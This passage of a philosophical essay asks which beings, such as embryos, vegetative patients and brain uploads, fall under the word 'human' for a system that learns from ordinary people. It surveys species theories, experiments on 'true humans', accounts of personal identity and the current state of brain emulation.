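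The boundary of "human" can also depend on what the category is for. When a blood bank decides who can receive a transfusion, it is concerned with bodies, so a useful category includes the vegetative patient and excludes the upload. For someone looking for a chess partner who remembers the 1990s, a useful category includes the upload and excludes the patient.

A commenter on *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* goes further and argues that some categories depend on the mind that uses them. The commenter would not be surprised to find a concept of the electron in an AI system, since electrons are the same for everyone. But what is "easy to understand" depends on who is trying to understand it, and a system to which the idea of effort doesn't apply might have no such concept. People tend not to notice when a concept depends on them in this way, and they assume that its boundary is out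 in the world. The commenter thinks human values depend heavily on the observer in this sense.

The biological sense of "human" seems to be more like "electron". The moral sense might be more like "easy to understand", if judgments about which beings are worth protecting depend on what the observer cares about. Philosophers who believe in objective moral facts would reject this, and could say that who matters is as independent of us as the electron is, although a system would still need some way to detect it. It also isn't always obvious which concepts depend on the observer. One participant in the same discussion listed "marriage" as a concept that doesn't. Another pointed out that after an annulment and a divorce, a Catholic priest might say a couple had never been married, while other people would say they had.

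A system might still learn a category that depends on human observers. Someone else in that discussion argues that an AI system can't predict people well without modelling what they value, so it should end up with a representation of human values, whether or not it shares them. By the same reasoning, a good enough system would correctly predict which beings each of us would call human. It would predict that Warren and Noonan disagree about embryos, but it would need some other basis for choosing between them.

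Wentworth's test for whether a word lacks a natural category is whether people get confused whenever they try to use it with each other, because nobody has quite the same concept. People use "human" without this confusion in almost every conversation, but they often get confused in arguments about abortion, because one side may be using Warren's genetic sense and the other her moral sense. "Human" therefore seems to refer to several natural categories rather than none.

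### Species as lineages and as clusters of traits

Biology is the obvious place to look for a boundary that doesn't depend on anyone's purposes. But biologists and philosophers disagree about what a species is, and two of the main accounts treat borderline beings differently.

In the 1970s, the biologist Michael Ghiselin and the philosopher David Hull argued that a species is a lineage, a single thing spread out over space and time, with a beginning and an end. Each organism is a part of it because of its ancestry. No particular trait is necessary, so a child born with an unusual number of chromosomes and a severe brain abnormality is as much a part of the human lineage as anyone. Traits aren't sufficient either. Hull argued that if an animal exactly like a pterodactyl evolved today, it would belong to a new species. By the same logic, a creature on another planet that matched us gene for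 gene would not be human.

This account clearly places a human embryo in the human lineage, because it comes from human reproduction. An upload seems just as clearly outside it. One could argue that uploading is a new form of descent, because copying a brain passes on information just as copying genes does. But a detailed biography also passes on information about its subject without being the subject's descendant, so anyone who argues this would have to explain why copying a brain counts as descent when writing a biography does not.

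The alternative is to treat a species as a cluster of traits. In the best-known version, the philosopher Richard Boyd proposed that members of a kind share a family of traits, none of them necessary for membership, because some mechanism keeps producing them together. In humans, the mechanism includes interbreeding, shared genes and a common pattern of development.

Anyone who defines species by their traits has to allow for life stages, since a caterpillar looks nothing like a butterfly. An embryo has very few of an adult's traits, but if the traits cover a whole human life, it is a typical human of its age. An upload has an adult's mental traits without the bodily ones. It has them because a machine copied them, not because it developed as humans do, so Boyd's version gives a strong reason to exclude it. A simpler version that only counted traits could include or exclude it, depending on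 how many mental traits were on the list, just as the toy classifier changed its answers when the mind was represented by four features instead of one.

On the main biological accounts, an embryo usually belongs to the species and an upload does not, though both conclusions follow more firmly from the lineage account. Neither account gives a perfectly sharp boundary. Taxonomists still disagree about whether Neanderthals were a separate species, even though many living people have some Neanderthal ancestors. Being part of the lineage also isn't enough to make something an organism, since a living skin cell is part of it.

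Even so, this is a fairly good boundary for a learner to find, though it is less clear that people mean it when they write "human". *Our Fellow Creatures*, a philosophical article on the moral importance of species, leaves room for doubt with the phrase "if being human is more than just a matter of genealogy".

### What the word's past use settles

In his 1945 paper "Verifiability", the philosopher Friedrich Waismann imagined meeting a being that looks, speaks and behaves like a man but is only one span tall, about nine inches. He thought we can't tell from our rules for using the word "man" whether it applies to this being, because it had never occurred to anyone that such a being might turn up.

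Waismann called this feature of words open texture and distinguished it from vagueness. "Heap" is vague because people already hesitate over real piles of sand, and they could fix this by agreeing on a minimum number of grains. With "man", nobody wonders about height until the tiny man appears. People could then add a rule about height, but the new definition would still not settle the next unforeseen case, such as a man old enough to remember King Darius of Persia.

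An upload is a good candidate for this kind of surprise. If Waismann is right, even a learner that had perfectly absorbed every past use of "human" could not tell from it whether the word covers uploads, because past use doesn't settle the question. Whoever first applies the word to an upload, or refuses to, would be deciding how to use it.

In the 1970s, Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam gave an influential argument that a word's past use settles more about what it applies to than its users realise. Putnam imagined a planet exactly like Earth, except that the liquid in its rivers and taps is a different compound, which he called XYZ. He argued that this liquid isn't water, even though it looks and tastes like it, because "water" refers to whatever has the same underlying structure as the stuff we have been calling water. On his view, this was already true in 1750, when nobody knew what that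 structure was. Kripke similarly argued that animals that looked just like tigers but were reptiles inside would not be tigers.

If "human" works like this, the word has a boundary that a learner could discover by studying biology. Whether the nine-inch man is human would depend on his cells and ancestry. An upload would be like XYZ, because it behaves like a human mind but has a completely different underlying structure. An embryo would be human even if it looked nothing like other humans. This is probably the best argument that a concept learned from ordinary people has a correct extension beyond those examples.

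The weak point is that examples don't determine which underlying structure a word refers to. The woman at the bus stop is an example of *Homo sapiens*, but also of a primate, an animal and a thinking being, and so are the eight billion others like her. Some words don't refer to a physical structure. A clock whose gears are replaced with a battery and a chip is still a clock, because its function makes it one. "Human" could work like "tiger" when a zoologist uses it and more like "clock" in an instruction about whom to protect.

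### Experiments on "true humans"

In *‘They’re Not True Humans’*, Phillips ran four experiments to test whether people use "human" in both a biological sense and a normative sense concerned with moral character. A puzzle about dehumanisation partly motivated the work. In 1993, a mob attacked Roma families in the Romanian village of Hadareni and killed three people. One member of the mob later called the victims people, then insisted that they were "not really people". Phillips suggests that such speakers may not be contradicting themselves, since they may accept that their victims belong to the species while denying that they are human in the normative sense.

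In the first experiment, 413 participants each read about one of four characters. The character was either a human named Jim or an alien named Xanthon, and was either very kind or a sadistic serial killer. The kind Xanthon had donated an organ to save someone's life. Participants then rated how natural two sentences sounded, from 1 for very weird to 7 for very natural. In one, the character was human in a biological sense but, in a deeper sense, "not a true human after all". In the other, the character was not biologically human but was, in a deeper sense, a true human.

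The sentence denying true humanity scored 4.41 for the cruel human and 3.28 for the cruel alien. The sentence granting it scored 4.71 for the kind alien and 3.43 for the kind human. We would expect this pattern if people have both senses, but the higher scores are not far above the scale's midpoint of 4. The 4.41 also suggests only weak agreement, because participants gave 3.28 to a sentence that begins with the plainly false claim that an alien is biologically human. The sentences also supplied the distinction between a biological sense and a deeper one, though Phillips found similar results after removing the word "biological".

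Another experiment showed that people don't deny that someone is a true human just because he has done something terrible. It compared a serial killer who shoots a petrol station attendant on a whim with a teenager who shoots one in a panic, during a robbery that his new friends pressured him into. The 412 participants agreed more strongly that the serial killer was not a true human (4.57, against 2.84 for the teenager). This was partly because they thought the serial killer's act came from who he was deep down.

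The most relevant experiment asked 700 people how natural it sounded to say that a man who completely lacked one trait was not a true human. Higher scores mean it sounded more natural.

| What the man lacks | Average rating (1–7) |
|---|---|
| Morals | 4.03 |
| Emotions | 3.83 |
| Culture | 3.39 |
| Open-mindedness | 3.33 |
| Rationality | 2.85 |
| Sociability | 2.82 |
| Intelligence | 2.75 |

Reasoning is one of Warren's five criteria for personhood, but these participants thought it fairly strange to say that a man was not a true human because he was irrational or unintelligent. The normative sense of "human" therefore differs from the philosophers' concept of a person. A system that learned this sense from ordinary text would learn something about goodness and feeling but would still lack a category for beings that think. In a further experiment with 427 people, which varied morals and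 emotions separately, both affected the ratings, but morals had a much larger effect.

The psychologist Paul Bloom objected that an evil person falls short of the ideal human, so people who deny that he is a "true human" might only be condemning him. Phillips tested this in *Normative Dehumanization and the Ordinary Concept of a True Human* by asking 204 people to compare Michael, who has never done anything wrong, with William, who tries to be good but sometimes lies or cheats. On a scale from 0 to 100, Michael scored higher as an ideal human (75.7 against 56.3), but William scored higher as a true human (83.8 against 64.8). This is good evidence that people don't use "true human" only as praise. It also suggests that if engineers edited an upload to make it morally perfect, people might consider it less human than the flawed original.

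A kind upload with ordinary emotions might well count as a true human, since a kind alien did. But it would be dangerous for a system to protect the upload for that reason, because the same category excludes living murderers and anyone else whom enough people regard as evil.

### The same individual, but no longer a person

Nichols and Bruno argued in 2010 that most people think someone can continue to exist only if their psychology continues. Berniūnas and Dranseika disagreed in *Folk concepts of person and identity* (2016). They gave participants cases such as a man in a vegetative state after a car accident and a man whose brain is surgically moved into a robot body. Like Nichols and Bruno, they assumed that participants who still used the man's name for whoever existed afterwards regarded him as the same individual.

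They concluded that people have separate concepts of a person and of an individual, and can consider someone the same individual even after they stop classifying him as a person. Their results also suggested that people don't think either concept requires psychological continuity. This would explain how a family can say that a vegetative patient is still their mother while doubting that she is still a person.

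One difficulty with such studies is that "not the same person" can be a remark about character, as when families say it of a relative with dementia. Lithuanian has two phrases for "the same", *tas pats* for "one and the same" and *toks pats* for "just alike". Everett, Skorburg and Savulescu (2020), in *The moral self and moral duties*, report that when Berniūnas and Dranseika used these phrases to separate the two meanings, Lithuanian participants were significantly more likely to agree that someone who had lost his memories was the same person.

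Everett and colleagues also ran their own study, in which 290 Americans imagined that a mad scientist had swapped the brains of a stranger and someone close to them. When the swap caused no mental changes, 76% said that the patient with their loved one's brain was their loved one. When both patients also lost all their memories, 63% said so, and when both lost their moral conscience, 51% did. Most of the others said that neither patient was their loved one, and fewer than one in ten chose the patient with the loved one's body.

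Most people thought their loved one survived total amnesia, which supports Berniūnas and Dranseika. But we can infer little about uploads from these results. The brain is both part of the body and the seat of the mind, so participants who thought the person went with the brain could have been tracking either, whereas an upload would keep the mental links but not the brain.

The fall to 51% is harder to interpret, because losing their conscience makes someone a worse person but not obviously a different individual. *One—But Not the Same* cites an earlier finding by Kevin Tobia that people are more likely to say someone is still the same person if their character improves than if it gets worse. If people were tracking only identity, the direction of the change should not matter. Everett and colleagues argue that something like identity is still involved, because participants whose loved one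 had lost their conscience were also more likely to choose to save neither patient.

Proper names don't solve the problem. Dranseika, Dagys and Berniūnas, in *Proper names, rigidity, and empirical studies on judgments of identity across transformations*, cast doubt on the method that Berniūnas and Dranseika had used earlier. Someone who complains that Las Vegas isn't Las Vegas any more doesn't believe that a different city has replaced it. Similarly, a participant who says that a patient is "no longer Jim" may only mean that Jim has changed. The distinction between a person and an individual is still plausible, but these experiments don't show exactly where people draw it.

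### How many categories a learner might find

A system that learned from ordinary people could find at least four categories behind "human" and related phrases: living members of the species, beings that think and remember, "true humans" with feelings and a decent character, and particular individuals whom people go on calling by the same name. The upload of a kind man is not a member of the species, but if he is conscious, he is a thinking being and probably counts as a true human. A living serial killer is a member of the species and a thinking being, but people are reluctant to call him a true human. A patient in a vegetative state may no longer be a thinking being, even though her family still sees her as the same individual.

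Some of these categories are easier for a learner to tell apart than others. Newspapers often describe murderers as monsters, so ordinary data contain many cases in which someone belongs to the species but is not, in the writer's view, truly human. A system can learn from these cases that the two categories differ. Ordinary data contain far fewer beings that think like us but don't belong to the species, and nearly all of those are fictional. A system could therefore correctly learn that "protect every human" includes murderers while learning very little about whether it includes uploads.

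## Biological and psychological accounts of what we are

Whether a patient in a vegetative state still exists depends on what sort of thing she was and what it takes for a thing of that sort to go on existing. Whether her relatives still call her by her name doesn't settle the question. The biological account implies that she still exists, and the psychological account implies that she doesn't. On a third view, she existed only as long as her brain could support consciousness. All three views are about being the same individual, not about being alike.

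### Locke's man and Locke's person

An oak remains the same oak as it grows and loses branches, even if none of its original matter is left. Locke, in *An essay concerning human understanding*, proposes that this is because a plant lasts as long as a single life organises its changing matter. He applies the same rule to animals and to a "man", by which he means a human animal. An embryo and the adult it grows into are the same man because they share one life. Reason is irrelevant to whether something is a man in this sense. Locke thought that people would call a creature of human shape a man even if it had no more reason than a cat, and that they would call a philosophising parrot a very intelligent parrot.

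Locke holds that a person is a thinking being whose identity extends as far as its consciousness. He imagines a prince's soul, carrying all the prince's memories, entering the body of a cobbler whose own soul has left. He claims everyone can see that the resulting being is the same person as the prince and is accountable only for the prince's actions. However, Locke considers him the same man as the cobbler. Similarly, someone who permanently forgets part of his life is still the same man who lived it, but no longer the same person.

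Locke was partly interested in responsibility. He called "person" a forensic term, meaning one used in questions of blame and reward, and he wanted to explain how God could justly judge people resurrected in new bodies. He therefore gave one condition for the survival of a human animal and another for the survival of a person. Much of the modern debate is about which condition applies to us.

### The psychological account

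The simplest theory in Locke's spirit is that a past or future being is you if one of you can remember an experience the other had. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on personal identity gives a counterexample. A student pays a fine for overdue library books. As a middle-aged lawyer, she remembers paying it. As an old woman, she remembers her legal career but nothing of her youth. The theory implies that the student is the lawyer and the lawyer is the old woman, but that the student is not the old woman. This is impossible, because if a = b and b = c, then a = c. The theory also implies that you did not exist during last night's dreamless sleep, because there was no experience for you to remember.

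Modern defenders, of whom Derek Parfit is the best known, rely on two broader relations. The encyclopedia defines them in terms of causes, following the philosopher Sydney Shoemaker:

- You are psychologically connected with a future being if its mental states at that time exist in large part because of your mental states now, and the causal link is of the right sort.
- You are psychologically continuous with a future being if a chain of such connections links the two of you, even if no single connection covers the whole distance.

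Lasting beliefs, preferences and intentions are connections too, as well as memory. The old woman may have few direct connections with the student, but she is continuous with the student through the lawyer. Sleep is no longer a problem either, because most of your beliefs last through the night.

On the psychological account, a past or future being is you if and only if it is psychologically continuous with you as you are now, and no other being at that time is continuous with you in this way.

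Philosophers disagree widely about what counts as "of the right sort". Suppose a machine copied everything in your mind onto someone else's brain, replacing what was there, and erased the contents of your own. Shoemaker thought you could move to a new body this way, but Peter Unger, who also holds a psychological account, thought you could not.

### The biological account

Eric Olson is the most prominent defender of animalism, the usual name for the biological account. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animalism* (2014) divides the view into two claims. The first is that each of us is an animal of the species *Homo sapiens*, and doesn't merely have an animal body. The second is that we persist over time as animals do. In Olson's version, a later being is you if and only if it continues your life processes, such as metabolism, breathing and circulation. This is close to Locke's condition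 for being the same man.

Animalists disagree about death. Olson thinks that you stop existing when you die, and that strictly speaking there is no such thing as a dead animal. Others, such as David Mackie, think that you continue to exist as a corpse until your body loses too much of its structure.

Most animalists accept something like Locke's definition of a person, but they treat being a person as a phase, like being a teenager. According to Olson, a human animal usually becomes a person at around age two. It can stop being a person without ceasing to exist, as when someone falls into a permanent vegetative state. Animalism leaves open whether robots or aliens could be persons. An animalist can therefore accept that an upload of you would be a person while denying that it would be you.

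### The embodied-mind view

The moral philosopher Jeff McMahan defends a position between these two. On his embodied-mind view, each of us continues to exist as long as enough of the same brain can still support consciousness. *Personal Identity Theory*, a chapter of a book on bioethics, calls this the "mind-based account". Any kind of experience is enough, so a newborn who can feel cold is already one of us, and so is a man with dementia who has forgotten his own name. On this view, we begin when a fetus first becomes capable of consciousness, in the later months of pregnancy, and we end when we permanently lose that capacity.

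On this view, you survive only if you keep the same brain, so a perfect copy of your mind would not be you. Unlike on the psychological account, you could survive the loss of all your memories and character traits.

Its defenders have to explain how you relate to your organism, which existed before you did and may outlast you. One answer is that you are part of it, roughly the working parts of the brain that produce consciousness. McMahan holds a view of this kind, and Parfit defended one in 2012. Another answer is that the organism constitutes you, as a lump of bronze constitutes a statue. The bronze existed before the statue and would still exist if someone melted the statue down.

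### The transplanted brain

The main argument for the psychological account is a modern version of the prince and the cobbler. Surgeons remove Alfred's cerebrum, the large upper part of the brain, and put it into the head of Bill, whose own cerebrum they have taken out. The patient in Bill's body wakes up with Alfred's memories, values and plans. Alfred's old body is still alive but has no mind. The argument is then:

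1. The person who wakes up in Bill's body is Alfred.
2. No organism has moved. The surgeons moved an organ from one organism to another, as in a liver transplant.
3. If Alfred were an organism, he would have stayed behind.
4. So Alfred is not an organism.

Animalists generally admit that the first premise is attractive. *Personal Identity Theory* suggests that we may believe it because we overgeneralise. In every case we have encountered, a continuing mental life has gone with a continuing biological life, so we have never had to choose between them. The toy classifier had the same problem with uploads. If our intuition about Alfred comes from a concept we learned from examples of ordinary people, it may be no more reliable here than the classifier was.

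Paul Snowdon gives another reason to doubt the first premise, though it doesn't refute it. Suppose a tumour will kill you unless surgeons replace your brain with a healthy donated one. The operation would destroy your memories, plans and preferences. It isn't obvious that you would fail to survive, even if the new brain came with the donor's memories. And if the patient who wakes up might be you, it isn't obvious that the patient is the donor.

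Mark Johnston raised another problem that the transplant causes for animalists. Halfway through the operation, Alfred's cerebrum is in a dish, and machines are keeping it alive and conscious. It seems to be a person. Animalists can't say that it is Alfred, because they think Alfred is the mindless body on the table. That leaves them with two unappealing options. Either the cerebrum was already a person inside Alfred's head, in which case there were two persons there all along, or the surgeons created a person just by cutting away the tissue around it.

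But the argument supports the embodied-mind view as much as it supports the psychological account, because Alfred's brain and his psychology move together. So even if the argument succeeds, it doesn't show that Alfred could survive as a computer copy.

### The animal in your chair

The standard argument for the biological account has only three premises:

1. There is a human animal sitting in your chair.
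2. That animal is thinking.
3. You are the thinking being sitting in your chair.
4. So you are that animal.

The first premise is very hard to deny, but Shoemaker rejects the second. He argues that a mental state must have its typical effects in the same being that has the state. If surgeons transplanted your cerebrum, your present intentions would produce actions in the recipient, so the recipient must be you. Any thinking being must therefore go where its psychology goes. Animals don't, so they can't think. But his argument seems to imply that dogs and chimpanzees have no mental states either, which is hard to believe.

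Rejecting the third premise means accepting that there is more than one thinker in your chair. It is then unclear which of them owns your car, and how you could know which one you are, since the animal would have the same evidence as you. Harold Noonan replies that the word "I" refers only to persons, and that only beings that persist through psychological continuity count as persons. When the animal thinks "I am a person", its thought is therefore about you and is true. This view is consistent, but it implies that the animal cannot think about itself in the first person.

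A better reply is that the argument supports too many conclusions. There is a human head where you are, and it is thinking, so if you are the thinking being there, you are a head. The same reasoning would show that you are everything from the waist up. You can't be all of these things, so animalists need a reason to choose the whole animal. Peter van Inwagen's reason is that living organisms are the only composite objects, so there are no heads. Few people who aren't already animalists will find the claim that there are no heads easier to accept than the claim that they are not animals.

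McMahan holds that the animal thinks only because it has a thinking part, much as a car is loud only because its horn is. He also discusses rare conjoined twins who have separate heads but share a body below the neck. They are clearly two people, so if there is only one animal, they can't both be identical to it, and animalism is false. An animalist would have to argue that there are two animals.

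### Whether you were ever a fetus

Animalists have another argument that doesn't depend on counting thinkers. People looking at an ultrasound of a 12-week fetus usually think that it will be born, learn to speak and become an adult. But no adult is psychologically continuous with a 12-week fetus, because the fetus has no mental states to pass on. If psychological continuity is necessary for our survival, none of us was ever an early fetus. The embodied-mind view also implies this.

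One solution is to limit the psychological account to persons. It would then cover only when a person at one time is the same as a *person* at another, so it would imply nothing about fetuses. But it would also imply nothing about whether you could survive in a vegetative state, and its defenders usually want to rule out such survival.

They do better to accept that you were never a fetus. The organism that now constitutes you was once a 12-week fetus, but you did not exist yet, just as a statue does not exist while its bronze is still a shapeless lump. This is a little odd, but it isn't absurd. Nobody remembers being a fetus, and the way people talk about ultrasound pictures is weak evidence about what we are.

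Newborns are a more serious problem for accounts that say we are essentially beings with reason or self-awareness. Newborns have neither, so these accounts imply that none of us was ever a newborn. *Personal Identity Theory* rejects all such accounts for this reason. The embodied-mind view avoids the problem because newborns are conscious.

Marya Schechtman avoids it differently, by making our survival partly social. A newborn already has a name and a family who treat it as one of them, and on her account this can be enough to make it a person. But some society might not recognise newborns as members, and *Personal Identity Theory* points out that its children would never have been newborns, although they would have developed just like children anywhere else.

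### One person with two continuers

Surgeons sometimes remove half of a patient's cerebrum to treat severe epilepsy, and patients can survive. On the psychological account, you would also survive if surgeons destroyed one half of your cerebrum and transplanted the other. But suppose they transplant each half into a different empty head. Philosophers call this fission, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy names the two recipients Lefty and Righty. Each is psychologically continuous with you, but you can't be both, because they are two people and you are one, and neither has a better claim to be you.

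David Lewis's solution was that two people existed all along and shared a body until the operation, like two roads that share a stretch before they fork. If so, the number of people sitting in your chair now would depend on what surgeons do years later.

The more common solution is to add that a future being is you only if no other being is also continuous with you. Neither Lefty nor Righty is then you, so fission ends your existence. This too has strange results. You survive if the surgeons save only one half of your brain, but not if they save both. And if copying is the right sort of cause for psychological continuity, someone could end your existence by copying your mind elsewhere without touching you. In Chalmers's example, the man who gets up in Dave's unharmed body would not be Dave, because a copy of Dave's mind was running on a computer.

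Parfit drew a more radical conclusion, that identity is not what matters in survival. His reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. If only Lefty woke up, you would have everything you ordinarily want from survival.
2. Righty's waking up in another room takes nothing away from your relation to Lefty.
3. But if both wake up, you no longer exist.
4. So what you have reason to want is not your own continued existence.

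On his view, you have reason to want someone in the future to be psychologically connected or continuous with you. Continuing to exist is just the usual way to get this. It would be bizarre to pay the surgeons to destroy one half of your brain so that you could go on existing as the recipient of the other half.

Lewis would deny the third premise, since he thinks both people survive. Ernest Sosa and Trenton Merricks argue that identity does matter. But if Parfit is right, animalists can use his conclusion against the transplant argument. Alfred may have good reason to care about the person in Bill's body whether or not that person is Alfred. Our strong feeling that Alfred has moved could then be a judgment about what matters to him, and only weak evidence of where he is.

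### Williams and the reversal of intuition

*The Self and the Future* (Williams, 1970) describes a single procedure in two ways and gets opposite reactions. In the first version, a machine swaps the information in two people's brains, A's and B's. Afterwards, one of the resulting people will receive $100,000 and the other will be tortured. A has to choose beforehand who gets what, on selfish grounds. Suppose he asks for the money to go to the person in B's body, and the experimenter does the reverse. The person in B's body will then remember making that choice and complain that the experimenter ignored it. It seems natural to conclude that A and B have swapped bodies, and that A chose wisely.

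In the second version, someone tells you that you will be tortured tomorrow. He adds that before the torture you will forget this conversation, then everything else, and then acquire false memories that fit another living person's past, copied from that person's brain. You would probably be just as afraid of the torture, and also afraid of the changes to your mind. But the same things happen to A in the first version.

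To find where the reactions part company, Williams sets out six cases. In each, A is tortured after the change described.

| Case | What happens first |
|---|---|
| 1 | A loses all his memories |
| 2 | A's character changes too |
| 3 | A also acquires invented memories |
| 4 | The new character and memories match B's |
| 5 | They come from B's brain, and B stays as he was |
| 6 | The same, but B also receives A's character and memories |

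A clearly has reason to fear the pain in case 1, and it is hard to see how any later step could remove that reason. The last step changes what happens to B but not what happens to A's body and brain. Yet that step produces case 6, the swap in which A seemed to have escaped into B's body.

Williams thinks that calling the cases in the middle borderline might satisfy an observer but is useless to A. If A knows that one of five people will be hurt, he can be partly afraid, because either he will be the one hurt or he won't. In a truly borderline case, neither will be true, and A can't half-expect to feel pain. Settling the matter by convention is even worse. Lawyers can decide who owns a piece of property that has gone through strange changes, but their decision about who counts as A would give A no reason to stop being afraid.

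Williams tentatively concludes that A should arrange for the pain to go to the person in B's body, although he admits this would be risky. He also notes that the swap looks convincing partly because the experimenter made it neat. The same machine could have left B unchanged, as in case 5, or produced two people with A's memories.

Since both versions describe the same procedure, at least one of the reactions must be mistaken. This weakens the transplant argument, whose first premise relies on a similar reaction to a similarly neat story. But it doesn't show that Olson is right, because the fear of torture is an intuition too. The embodied-mind view also explains that fear just as well as animalism does, since A's brain stays in A's head in all six cases, still able to feel pain.

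Ninan (2021), in *Williams on the Self and the Future*, summarises the contrast by saying that imagining the case in the first person supports bodily continuity, while imagining it in the third person supports psychological continuity. But Nichols and Bruno found the same pattern of answers when they told both stories in the same grammatical person, so the difference in grammar probably isn't the cause.

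It is also unclear how common the reversal is. *On Scepticism About Personal Identity Thought Experiments* reports tests of similar stories on Americans recruited online. Some participants imagined a brain transplant that either preserved their memories and values or did not. Others imagined doctors wiping their minds and then giving them painful injections. In the first experiment, with 733 participants, most people in every condition said they would survive or feel the pain, though the majority was smaller for a transplant that lost all their memories. In the second, with 1,109 participants, most people gave the same answer even when told that no stream of consciousness connected the patient before and after.

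These answers are consistent with each other, but they fit none of the three accounts well. The paper suggests that people may have a very thin idea of survival, perhaps of a soul that can lose every memory and trait, alongside richer ideas that they use to keep track of one another and assign blame. A more ordinary explanation is that people took "Do you survive the procedure?" as a medical question about whether the patient lives. The researchers also excluded more than half of the original participants, mostly for failing attention and comprehension checks. Still, a system that learned from these answers might learn to treat whoever wakes up after an operation as the patient who went in.

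### What each account implies about the borderline beings

For each being below, the question is whether it is the same individual as the ordinary adult who came before it or who will develop from it.

| Being | Biological account | Psychological account | Embodied-mind view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early fetus | Yes | No | No |
| Late fetus, once it can be conscious | Yes | Probably not | Yes |
| Patient in a permanent vegetative state | Yes | No | No |
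| Person with deep dementia | Yes | Doubtful | Yes, while any capacity for consciousness remains |
| Upload | No | Yes, if copying is the right sort of cause and there is no other continuer | No |

A late fetus may feel things, but the later adult inherits little or nothing from its mental life, so the psychological account probably excludes it. Deep dementia is a doubtful case because a person can lose connectedness but keep continuity. A woman who has lost nearly all her memories and character has few direct connections with her earlier self. But if the decline was gradual, each day may be connected with the one before, which would preserve continuity. People in the early stages of dementia often fear the late stages for their own sake, which suggests that they expect to still exist then.

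The upload's answers are for an ordinary scan and copy, and gradually replacing a living brain might change them.

Most philosophers writing on the subject since the early twentieth century have favoured some psychological account, and animalists are still a minority. *Personal Identity Theory* instead treats the biological and mind-based accounts as the most plausible, and recommends policies that fit both as far as possible. The two accounts agree about the late fetus, the person with dementia and the upload, but not about the early fetus or the vegetative patient. We don't have an argument strong enough to settle those last two cases, since there are serious replies to both the transplant and thinking-animal arguments.

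Even correct answers would not by themselves settle which of these beings are human or which matter. Sepetyi (2025), in *Personal identity and bioethical issues in the vicinity*, argues that philosophers often talk past one another because "person" can mean an organism, a subject of experience or someone developing a personality. Theories of "personal identity" may therefore differ because they are about different things.

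An early fetus is a human organism on all three accounts, although two of them imply that no adult was ever an early fetus. *Personal Identity Theory* allows that each of us may once have been an early fetus, but denies that it has moral status. Someone else could hold that the fetus matters morally because of what it can become, even if it isn't yet one of us. Likewise, a system that deleted DigiDave merely because he wasn't Dave could be killing a different person.

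## Uploads and brain emulations

On most views, deleting DigiDave would wrong him only if he was conscious. He can't be built yet, so nobody can examine him. The most advanced emulation work is on worms and flies, though some people already call the results uploads.

### What an emulation has to reproduce

A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, which signal to each other across junctions called synapses. A connectome is a map of these connections. Mineault explains that it amounts to a huge table of the number of synapses from each neuron to every other. The table leaves out how strong each synapse is, how long a signal takes to cross it and how each neuron responds electrically. In *Functional Tests Guide Complex "Fidelity" Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, Linssen and Koene (2025) point out that a brain's state also includes properties such as ion concentrations and the density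 of receptors. To build an emulation, researchers therefore also need recordings of living brains and a computer model that combines all the data.

Some of the best maps are of fruit flies. *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome* (Berg, Beckett and colleagues, 2025) maps a male fly's brain and nerve cord, the insect version of a spinal cord. Seven microscopes took 13 months to image it, software traced the neurons, and correcting the software's mistakes took about 44 person-years. The map has 166,691 neurons, and Google Research's *A connectomics milestone*, from September 2026, describes it as the largest brain map to date. The map is still incomplete, because the team could match both sides to corrected neurons for only 40.1% of connections.

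Researchers have to turn a brain map into a model before they can run it. Mineault describes how Shiu and colleagues did this in 2024 in about the simplest way possible, using an earlier fly map. Each simulated neuron added up its inputs and fired when the total passed a threshold. Every neuron had the same properties, and a single constant, found by trial and error, scaled the strength of all the synapses. When the researchers switched on the neurons that detect sugar, the model activated the neurons that control feeding, even though nobody had trained it to do so.

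In early 2026, the company Eon Systems joined this model to a simulated body. Its video shows a fly walking towards a virtual banana, stopping to clean dust off itself and then eating. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) explains that every 15 milliseconds, the program turns what the body touches and tastes into activity in the model's sensory neurons, calculates the brain's response and uses it to steer the body. But a separate controller, which learned to walk by imitating real flies, moves the legs. Eon uses only a few of the more than 1,000 neurons that carry commands down from a real fly's brain, and its engineers chose by hand how much each one affects the body. The model also has almost no ability to learn or get hungry. Eon acknowledges these limits and says the simulation doesn't prove that wiring alone could produce everything a fly does.

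Lifelike behaviour is surprisingly easy to produce. In *The digital sphinx*, Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) connected a simulated fly body to a worm's 302-neuron connectome. They fed signals from the fly's body into the worm's sensory neurons at random, and trained an artificial network to translate the worm's output into leg movements. The fly walked very realistically, although worms have no legs. They think a randomly wired network would have worked just as well as the worm's connectome, because all the learning took place in the translating network. An AI system that identified emulations by their behaviour would therefore be easy to fool.

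A language model could also learn the word "upload" partly from text about things that aren't uploads. Brunton and colleagues note that some people have called virtual animals like these "uploads". After the male fly map came out, people posted videos of fly brains playing Doom and the rhythm game Beat Saber. Mineault found that most of the demos with available code didn't run a full loop from sensing to movement. The Beat Saber fly had trained so heavily on one track that it couldn't play others, and it made little use of what it saw.

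Human emulations are much further away. A mouse has 70 million neurons, and researchers have detailed models of only parts of its brain, such as a column of 230,000 neurons in the visual cortex. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation*, from May 2026, estimates three to eight years for a full fly or zebrafish emulation and a few decades for a human one.

According to *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025), the field mostly lacks good experimental data. Computing power is a smaller obstacle. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (Bradley and Saad, 2025) cites a simulation of about 68 billion neurons, modelled on the human cerebellum, though it ran 600 times slower than the activity it modelled. Mapping cost around $16,000 per neuron in 1986 and may cost about $1 by 2030, but even at that price, mapping a human brain would cost some $86 billion. Most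 of the expense comes from correcting the map by hand. *Building Brains on a Computer* (Schons) reports a 2023 estimate that these corrections would cost $7–21 billion for a mouse brain, compared with $200–300 million for the imaging. If AI takes over the corrections, human emulations could arrive much sooner than people expect.

### Whether an upload would be conscious

Chalmers divides theorists of consciousness into biological theorists, who think only living things can be conscious, and functionalists, who think anything with the right causal organisation can be, whatever it is made of. He leans towards functionalism. We don't know how a computer could produce consciousness, but we don't know how neurons do it either, so our ignorance is no special reason to doubt that a computer could.

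His main argument imagines replacing Dave's brain piece by piece. It assumes that a chip could respond to every input exactly as a neuron does, which would be false if neurons do something that no computer can calculate. It then goes like this:

1. Engineers replace one of Dave's neurons with a chip. The neighbouring neurons receive the same signals as before, so Dave behaves as before and still says he is conscious.
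2. They continue until his whole brain is electronic. His behaviour never changes.
3. Along the way, his consciousness either disappeared suddenly, faded gradually or stayed.
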